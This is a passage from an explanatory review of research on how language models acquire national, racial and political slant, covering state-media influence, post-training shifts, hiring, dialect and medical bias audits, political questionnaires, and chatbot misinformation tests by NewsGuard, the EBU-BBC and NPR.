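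The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the one in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or slightly more favourable in English.

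This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Many of their languages have little text online, which could make a model's answers vaguer and more polite. However, the same languages showed no such pattern for questions about the United States, which makes that explanation less likely. Turkmenistan is one of the 37 countries, so the result also fits Li and colleagues' finding that state media makes up an unusually large share of the web pages in Turkmen. The pattern was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

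Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that the paper spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and that the companies had essentially retired the models it tested by the time it was published. The team therefore repeated the tests on newer models. In *Model Audit*, all nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* found the same relationship with press freedom as before.

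These repeats left out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study included refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese–English test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of those in the cross-national test. The results for these models therefore cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive. Their collection includes only some of the text that the Chinese state influences. The Llama experiment used continued pre-training, and they do not know how closely this resembles commercial training. Nobody can observe a commercial model that never learned from state-influenced text. They still argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. In Good Authority, they add that they have no evidence that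 governments have deliberately tried to influence models.

A difference between languages could also arise without scripts. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China's government than people who write in English, whatever the state tells newspapers to print. Censorship could have a similar effect by removing critical pages, and a search for copied scripts could not detect this form of state influence.

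### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the humans, not the data*, by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, compares seven base models with the assistants their developers made from them. All are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three come from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

Each question describes a clash between two countries. In one, a military plane from one country strays across the other's border and the other shoots it down. The researchers filled in the names from 28 pairings of eight countries and balanced the roles, so that no country was always the aggressor. They asked which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name it more often in answer to the first question and less often in answer to the second. Of 79 scenarios, the researchers kept the 31 in which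 the answers usually reversed like this.

Bladon and Bent measured each model's preference without having it write anything. They took the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B" and converted them to log-odds. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it.

| Model | Developer's country | Base model, in English | Assistant, in English | Change in English | Change in Chinese |
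|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | US | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 | about −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 8B | US | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 | about −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | +1.94 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | about +0.8 |

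The last column and some of the Western models' figures are derived from other numbers in the paper. In English, six of the seven models (all except Yi) moved towards the developer's side, meaning towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones.

Qwen, made by Alibaba, changed the most. Its base model showed no significant preference, while the assistant favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The paper calls this an 18-fold shift, but the odds started slightly below even, so the shift was about 21-fold. When the researchers told the assistant to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference weakened but remained clear. It also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so the preference does not depend on facts about the real China.

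The evidence for the general claim is much weaker than the evidence for the Qwen result. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the changes gives a P value of 0.032. GLM's base model behaves so differently from the others that it may already have been trained on instructions, and Bladon and Bent exclude it when they describe base models as nearly neutral. If GLM is also excluded from the count of shifts, five of the remaining six models move the same way, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

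"Towards the developer's side" also only partly fits the Western results. The French-made Mistral assistant scored −1.46 on favouring France when questioned in English. It favoured France only when the question was in French, at +0.45. The Western assistants were least favourable to China when its opponent was a country such as Indonesia or Canada, and most favourable when the opponent was the United States. If the two American models favoured their developers' home country, they would have been least favourable to China when the opponent was the United States. A habit of siding against great powers would fit these results better.

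The scores can also exaggerate what a user would notice. When the researchers let the models write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, Qwen picked China and its opponent almost equally often, because its tendency to choose whichever country was labelled "B" outweighed its preference for China. Its probabilities after the explanation still favoured China, but at odds of only about 2.3 to 1.

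The near-neutral base models may not be neutral either, because a base model with a strong slant might still treat "A" and "B" as arbitrary letters. Bladon and Bent reply that the method works on Qwen, since it detects a strong preference in the assistant. But that does not show that it works on the base model, and they accept that post-training may have made an existing slant visible. The problem is most obvious for Mistral, whose base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04% in English.

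The base models' scores are weak evidence of an earlier slant. All seven models lean against China in English. If they had no real leaning and were independent, all seven would fall on the same side about once in 64 times. They are not fully independent, because they probably share much of their web text, but that shared text is also the most obvious explanation for a shared leaning. Ceron and colleagues' result for Olmo 3's base model also suggests an early slant, though mainly on domestic policy.

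### How far the two papers conflict

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Waight and colleagues compare a model's answers in two languages, while Bladon and Bent mainly compare a model before and after post-training in one language. Suppose a base model scores 0 in English and 1 in Chinese, and post-training adds 3 to both. The gap between the languages is 1 before and after, so comparing languages would not reveal the effect of post-training. Testing the model in English before and after post-training would show the change of 3, but not the effect of language.

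DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* catches such cases by comparing different models in the same language. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China were about 40 times those of the average model. Chinese web text alone is unlikely to explain this, since the other models presumably learned from much of the same text. The developer's choices must matter a great deal, but those include which training data it selected as well as its post-training.

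The subjects differ too. State newspapers write constantly about the Communist Party and its leaders, so a model has plenty of their text to draw on when someone asks whether China is a democracy. They publish far less that is relevant to an imaginary border clash between China and Venezuela. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, on which Chinese state media has a fixed position.

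Where the two papers overlap, the results from the base models support the web-text explanation. All seven favoured China more when the question was in Chinese, with scores 0.06 to 0.81 higher. This gap existed before post-training, which on average did not significantly widen it. However, the researchers had a language model translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. A question that resembles state media should draw out more of what a model learned from state media, so the gap might be smaller in everyday Chinese.

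Post-training may also contribute to the language gap in Western assistants. In the same data, it moved Mistral, Llama and Gemma against China in English but hardly changed their scores in Chinese, so their language gaps widened mainly because their English answers became harsher. If the same happened to GPT and Claude, some of the gap that Waight and colleagues found would come from English post-training rather than from Chinese newspapers.

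Their cross-national study offers some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. The link with press freedom remained when they compared each country's language with Spanish instead of English, and it remained for three of the four models when they used Chinese. This evidence is not conclusive, because a tendency to criticise unfree governments could spread from English post-training to other major languages.

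The Llama experiment shows that a slant from pre-training can survive post-training, but it used only about 6,700 post-training examples, nearly all in English. When the team translated those examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted articles shrank. Commercial post-training is far more extensive and covers many languages, so it could weaken such a slant much further or, as with Qwen, produce a strong slant itself.

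The evidence that web text influences national slant is therefore strongest for differences between languages, and the evidence that post-training does is strongest for Qwen's overall preference. Neither paper shows that its mechanism accounts for most national slant. The contrast in "The humans, not the data" is also misleading, because post-training uses data too. The example answers may come from people, other models or the web. Bladon and Bent cannot tell which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether any developer intended them.

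### The experiment that would decide it

Post-training might add a slant that was not there before, or it might bring out one that the base model had already learned. Distinguishing these requires four versions of one model:

| | Trained without state text | Trained with state text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Assistant | C | D |

If each letter stands for a score on favouring China, B − A is the slant that state text causes before post-training, and C − A is the slant that post-training adds when there is no state text. (D − C) − (B − A) is how much post-training increases the slant caused by state text.

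Suppose A is 0, B is 0.1 and D is 2. If C is 1.9, post-training added nearly all of the slant, and the state text hardly mattered. If C is 0.1, the slant depended on the state text but barely showed before post-training. Bladon and Bent compared versions like B and D, so their result for Qwen fits either case. In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues compared versions like C and D, using only light post-training, so they could show that the text mattered but not how much post-training would add on its own.

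The model would have to learn from both English and Chinese, which rules out Olmo 3's English-language corpus. The state text should be spread throughout training rather than added at the end. To make the versions without state text, the researchers would have to find it by matching passages, since most copies are on unofficial sites, and replace it with independent writing on the same subjects. Both base models should then go through at least two kinds of post-training, one typical of a Western developer and one typical of a Chinese developer.

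All the versions should answer open questions about governments as well as forced choices between countries, in both languages. The base models would first need a few worked examples, and some questions with an obvious right answer to check that they can do the task. As a next step, Bladon and Bent propose testing a model at each stage of its post-training, which would take fewer resources. That could show when a preference appears, but not whether it would have appeared without the earlier text.

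## Tests of released models for stereotypes and political slant

Outsiders can study most commercial models only by putting questions to the finished model and looking for patterns in its answers. Researchers usually test for stereotypes by sending a model prompts that are identical except for a name, a dialect or the mention of a group. They often test for political slant by giving the model a questionnaire and placing its answers on a left-right scale.

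### Two applicants who differ only in name

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models with a method that economists use to test real employers. They took 6,006 American job advertisements and invented four pairs of applicants for each. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model, acting as a hiring manager, was given one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

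GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, made the same decision about both applicants in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 of the remaining 1,396 pairs, only the white applicant got an interview, and in 443 only the Black applicant did. The gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants

If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split about 698 to 698, and chance would seldom move either number by more than about 40. An earlier experiment that sent invented applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

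None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black ones. The results for gender were similar, as these five models show:

| Model | Race gap (positive favours white applicants) | Gender gap (positive favours men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
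| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4 mini are small enough that they could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias from the corpus and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, and their only evidence that older models favoured white applicants comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also gave one-word answers at a temperature of 0, so a tiny change in probability could turn a "no" into a "yes".

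Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. It treated the two applicants differently in 15% of pairs, but most of those differences cancelled out. A model can therefore be much more sensitive to names than its race gap suggests. Comparing pairs of white names with each other would show how many of the differences have nothing to do with race.

Comparing names only with other names can also miss an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested résumés without names. One Gemini model gave a weak résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A Claude model gave two stronger résumés higher scores with any of these names than with none. A test that compared only Black and white names might have found no difference in either model.

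### Judging people by dialect

Developers may have trained their models to ignore names as hints about race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested a less obvious hint, dialect. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence like "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The team got similar results with unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

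Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". The researchers use "covert" for prejudice that appears in responses to the dialect and "overt" for prejudice in answers to direct questions about the group.

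Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. A model that convicts most defendants on the evidence of a harmless tweet isn't weighing evidence, and the averages include old models that no court would use. The differences are therefore more useful as evidence that the models associate dialect with guilt and punishment than as an estimate of harm in real trials.

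Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to test the effect of human ratings. The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones changed no more than chance would explain. Human ratings therefore widened the gap by improving the overt answers, and the study does not show that they made covert prejudice worse. The researchers suspect that developers filter and train against open racism because they know about it, but don't look for mockery of the dialect, which therefore stays in the training data.

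Two studies from 2026 repeated the test on newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They report the gaps as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by how much the differences vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the gap for "articulate" favoured standard English by 0.59 to 0.69. When they rated the standard English and dialect versions of a tweet together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's rose by an average of 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants could therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score them one by one.

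Naming the dialect increased the bias in two of the models when they were given both tweets together. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier result from Hofmann and colleagues. But that study named a racial group rather than a dialect, and post-training may have reduced only the bias that appears when a racial group is named. The models in the Kondapally study also rated the tweet, not its writer. Some of the largest gaps were for "articulate" and "unsophisticated", which are partly judgements of style, while the gap for "determined" was negligible when the models were given one tweet at a time.

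In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested how ten open models would judge a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives became more likely after text in African American English, but the effect was small (d = 0.18). For comparison, they measured how much the probabilities changed when a person was said to like red rather than blue. Changing the dialect shifted the probabilities only modestly more, so much of the apparent effect may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

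The individual results are more informative than the average. Nigerian Pidgin made the word "foreign" much more likely for a neighbour, and "corrupt" and "lazy" more likely for a tenant. It also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which does not fit a consistent stereotype. Nigerian Standard English, a more formal variety, drew fewer negative adjectives than standard American English, so the models were not simply judging Nigerians more harshly. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

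### Race in medical answers

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested four chatbots for false medical claims about race: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They asked nine questions five times each, and two doctors checked every answer. All four chatbots falsely claimed that Black and white people have skin of different thickness. Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended adjusting a test of kidney function for race, and justified it with false claims about muscle mass. None repeated the old claim that white people have larger brains.

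The models' answers about lung capacity depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply how to calculate it, none of the four models' answers mentioned race, but they included race-based adjustments when the question specified a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer gave normal values as 10–15% lower for Black people.

The claims about kidneys and lungs differ from most misinformation because doctors used to follow them. Older textbooks and papers in a corpus would present them as correct, and a filter that favours academic writing would keep those texts. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal such errors, so their results do not measure how often answers to ordinary medical questions contain them.

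More recent tests describe the same patient with different labels. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the patient's stated race and sex but kept the symptoms and medical history the same. The models rated the treatment they recommended from 1 (monitoring) to 5 (surgery). GPT-5.4's average rating was 0.052 higher for Hispanic patients than for patients of unstated race, equivalent to one patient in 19 moving up a step. Gemini's was 0.026 higher for Black patients. Claude's ratings changed in the most ways, but no shift in any model reached 0.06 of a step.

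The choice of model affected the diagnosis far more than the label on the form did. The three models' diagnoses of the same X-rays agreed little better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers did not check which diagnoses were right, so they describe the shifts between labels as sensitivity to labels and not as clinical bias.

Other studies report larger effects for referrals to mental-health services. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* collected 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with bowel complaints. Black patients described as homeless had 1.63 times the comparison group's odds of being recommended a mental-health assessment, and patients on low incomes had 1.49 times the odds. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of the comparison group, odds 1.63 times as high would mean recommending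 one for about 29% of the Black patients described as homeless. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger test by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models recommended these assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

Whether such a difference is unfair depends on what it is compared with. Mental illness is more common among homeless people than in the general population, so a doctor might reasonably ask about it. But a sixfold difference is hard to defend on those grounds when the emergency patients' medical details were identical.

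Models can also exaggerate real differences when they invent patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering, write 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions. Compared with American statistics, the cases over-represented Black patients by a median of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that always wrote the most typical patient would exaggerate the proportions in its training data, just as it would by always picking the most likely word.

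### Left-of-centre answers, and how far to trust the score

Most tests of political slant find that assistants lean left. In *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), open models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neutral" to the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website. The researchers measured how closely each model agreed with five parties, converted this into seats in an imaginary parliament, and calculated the average position of the seats. Zero is the centre, and 100% would mean that the party furthest to the left held every seat. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the larger ones averaged 22%.

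The title's claim that bigger models lean further left has some support elsewhere. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and found stronger bias against right-wing names in the larger versions of Qwen and Llama. Right-wing politicians may also receive more negative press coverage, so the bias could reflect each person's reputation as well as their politics.

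By contrast, *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that size had little effect on political bias in the Llama and Falcon assistants. The largest Llama tested had only 13 billion parameters, so the study could have missed a change that appears at 70 billion. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) ranked 20 assistants by political bias. The larger versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma all ranked as more biased than the smaller ones, but Claude 3 Opus ranked as less biased than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Size is therefore a poor predictor of political bias across developers, presumably because their post-training differs.

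The bigger dispute is over the questionnaires. A Wahl-O-Mat result can depend on the language used. In Exler and colleagues' test, one model answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English. According to Faulborn and colleagues, a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues found that rewording the request significantly changed models' scores on the political compass test, and that models answered differently when they had to pick an option than when they could write freely.

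To measure political slant, Faulborn and colleagues put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 ways each and collected 88,110 answers, almost all in free text. The statements came from the political compass test and from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. GPT-3.5 gave a right-wing answer when it agreed that people who refuse work should not expect support from society, and a left-wing one when it agreed that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Overall, it looked further left on the compass test than on the survey.

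Wording mattered most for base models. One Llama base model came out moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". The assistants' scores moved less and mostly stayed left of centre, and GPT-4 was close to the middle. The objection therefore casts serious doubt on exact scores and on any political label for a base model, but much less on the direction of the slant in assistants.

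Rozado also used methods that don't rely on questionnaires. One compares a model's writing with speeches in the American Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. The same measure correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of 48 news outlets. Every assistant used vocabulary closer to the Democrats' in its policy proposals and comments on public figures. Some Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English, which would make any ordinary writer score closer to the Democrats. The assistants also proposed mostly left-leaning policies and wrote more positively about left-wing public figures, though both findings rely on GPT-4o mini's ratings.

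The slant almost disappears when the task leaves less room for opinion. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events. They measured whether each summary was closer to a left-wing or a right-wing outlet's report of the same event. Most were about equally close to both. Gemini's summaries were closer to the right-wing reports than GPT's were, but the difference was tiny (d = 0.14). Someone who asks for a summary of an article will therefore probably see much less slant than someone who asks what the government should do.

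### Training for truth and getting a political lean

Reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, can favour left-wing statements even when trained only for accuracy. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the few examples with political content, then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. The left-wing statements got the higher average score in 11 of 12 cases.

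Factual accuracy may explain part of the models' preference for left-wing statements. Political statements often contain factual claims, and if a left-wing statement about energy mentions that burning coal warms the planet, a model trained on science should score it higher, which would be accuracy rather than bias. But accuracy alone cannot easily explain why the preference was strongest on trade unions, where much of the dispute is about values, or why the models preferred the right-wing side on taxes and the death penalty.

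Fulay and colleagues also checked whether true statements and left-wing statements shared a style, such as fewer negative words. A simple program that learned only short word sequences showed the same lean on one of the four collections but not on the others. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so it may have made the left-wing ones more convincing. Or the models may have already learned from their training data that scientific writing and left-wing views tend to appear together. The researchers did not reach a conclusion about the cause.

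Neutrality is hard to define in these tests. A model that treats both sides equally on every topic will sometimes have to treat a false claim as favourably as a true one, while one that follows the evidence will favour whichever side is right about more of the facts in the test. Factual claims and value judgements need different standards, so a developer has to separate the two within a political statement, which none of the usual left–right scores does.

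### Hostile language and flattened disagreement

A single left–right score also reveals little about polarisation. Faulborn and colleagues subtract a model's support for left-wing statements from its support for right-wing ones. A model would score zero if it agreed with every statement from both sides, repeating each side's case, or if it answered "neutral" every time, obscuring their disagreement.

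Models can reproduce partisan hostility when prompted to do so. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which most models, when given a social identity, showed about as much loyalty to their own group and hostility to outsiders as people do. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, models that were not given an identity mostly wrote balanced summaries. These results fit the theory that a model draws on whichever camp's text the prompt resembles, although post-training could also explain the balanced summaries.

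The evidence on whether AI models narrow the range of views people hear is indirect. All 20 assistants in Rozado's ranking leaned left to some degree, so a person who consulted several of them would hear fewer views than someone who asked several neighbours. But an average lean does not show how much a model's answers vary. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask a model the same open question many times, without hinting at the user's politics, and compare the range of answers with the range in a public survey. They would also need to check whether the model describes each side in terms that side's supporters would accept.

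### The same slant from different sources

Exler and colleagues think it reasonable to guess that the left-wing lean comes from bias in the training data, but their test could not check this. Comparisons with base models conflict. Faulborn and colleagues found base models close to the centre on average, while Rozado found them slightly to the left with three of four methods. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work that found base models further right than the assistants made from them. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned left. Base models' incoherent answers may explain part of this disagreement.

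Prejudice against a dialect could also enter at more than one stage. Filters can remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, as C4's blocklist did, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models tended to prefer standard English. Either could make a finished model rate a tweet lower when it is written in African American English. A matched-prompt test would give the same result in both cases, so a developer could not tell from it whether to change the filters or the reward model.

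## Tests of chatbots for false information and propaganda

Testers can mark factual claims, unlike political opinions, as right or wrong. Published failure rates for leading chatbots still range from about 5% to more than 50%, mainly because testers ask different questions and count different things as failures. Some testers base their prompts on claims they know to be false. Others ask ordinary questions about the news, or record which websites chatbots rely on without judging the answers.

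### Prompts built from false claims

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly tested ten or eleven major chatbots since 2024. In a typical round, analysts take ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes an "innocent" prompt from a neutral user, a "leading" prompt from someone who already assumes the claim is true, and a "malign actor" prompt from someone who wants help spreading it. The analysts record whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no answer.

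According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated 18% of the false claims in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. For June 2025, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false answers, 38 non-responses and 198 debunks among 330 responses. The last column of this table leaves out the non-responses:

| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim | Repeated it, as a share of answers given |
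|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Much of the "doubling" therefore came from chatbots answering questions that they used to decline. They also debunked more claims. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that a broader failure rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. In January 2026, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The claims change every round, so some of the change in these rates may only reflect differences in how hard the falsehoods were to spot.

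NewsGuard blames the rise on web search, which chatbots adopted as they stopped refusing to answer questions. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) notes that search cannot explain the worsening results of Perplexity, a chatbot that has searched the web since its launch in December 2022. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later, according to the technology site The Decoder. Harder claims, more planted pages or changes to the system could each have contributed.

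The scores of individual chatbots are imprecise because each chatbot was given only 30 prompts. In August 2025, Claude repeated the claims in three answers (10%) and Gemini in five (16.67%).

The mix of prompts has a larger effect on the score. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones. A test with equal numbers of each would find a false-answer rate of 35%. If 95% of real questions were innocent, 4% leading and 1% malign, users would get a false answer about 11% of the time. NewsGuard replies that people do use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or to produce propaganda, and that a test should cover those uses. That is a fair reason to include such prompts, but the average still doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user will read false claims. A chatbot that writes a hoax on request might well answer a neutral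 question on the same subject correctly.

The failure rate also depends on the scoring rules and the language of the test. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises a June 2024 test in which 152 of 570 answers repeated a false story outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The failure rate is 32% if answers with disclaimers count as failures and 27% if they don't. In early 2025, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues tested chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard. Their *AI Misinformation Monitor* (2025) reports failure rates, including non-responses, above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

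NewsGuard sells its data to advertisers, governments and AI developers. The developers use it to train and restrict their models. NewsGuard therefore has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need such data, although that does not make its counts wrong.

The timing of these tests also makes them weak evidence about training data. In June 2025, online posts based on a misread flight map claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the country's war with Israel. Talbot and Olson report that six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim six days after it first appeared. No developer trains and releases a model that quickly, so the claim must have come from web search, the wording of the question or a guess. Search is the most likely source, since *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried the story. NewsGuard gave the Australian site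 a perfect reliability score, so even a search limited to highly rated outlets could have returned the error.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC instead tested chatbots with questions that people might ask about current events. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, 2025). The test used 30 core questions, according to the conference organiser Radiodays Europe.

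In an EBU–BBC study, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. The most common was poor sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had some fault, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

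Gemini also raised the average considerably. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 76% of its answers had significant problems, mostly because of its sourcing. If all four chatbots gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The broadcasters who ran the test compete with chatbots for audiences and want credit for their journalism, so it is unsurprising that attribution counts heavily in their scoring. A correct answer with a wrong link misleads readers about its source, but it is not misinformation about the event.

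The accuracy errors, which include invented details and outdated information, also have mixed causes. A model can give outdated information even if every page in its training corpus was true when it was written, because the corpus ends at a certain date.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, including claims about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes, before and after Full Fact had published articles on them. When a chatbot repeats an error after a correction has appeared online, its search may have missed the correction, or the chatbot may not have searched at all.

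For a separate benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The subjects ranged from simple facts to disputed ones such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. When they made mistakes, they typically gave outdated policies and figures, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In Full Fact's test on viral fakes, by contrast, several chatbots repeated falsehoods.

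### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's failure rate is easier to interpret next to that of a search engine, which is the alternative for most people. In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR compared six chatbots with search engines, using 30 questions that two NewsGuard researchers had developed. Each question came from a false narrative that China, Iran or Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives an example from June, when Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. The test question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

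NPR collected 180 chatbot answers and 120 first pages of results from four search engines. The chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 answers, or 6.7%. The rest, a little under a fifth, fell in between. The search engines failed to challenge the narrative on 18 pages, or 15%.

NPR judged chatbots and search engines by different rules. A page of search results failed only if all the information in its relevant links was false, so a page with one accurate link and several false ones passed. This rule favours the search engines, which makes the chatbots' better score more convincing. However, all the answers concern the same 30 narratives, so a few unusual narratives could account for much of the gap.

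The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. NPR collected 62 of them, and a majority debunked the false narrative. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

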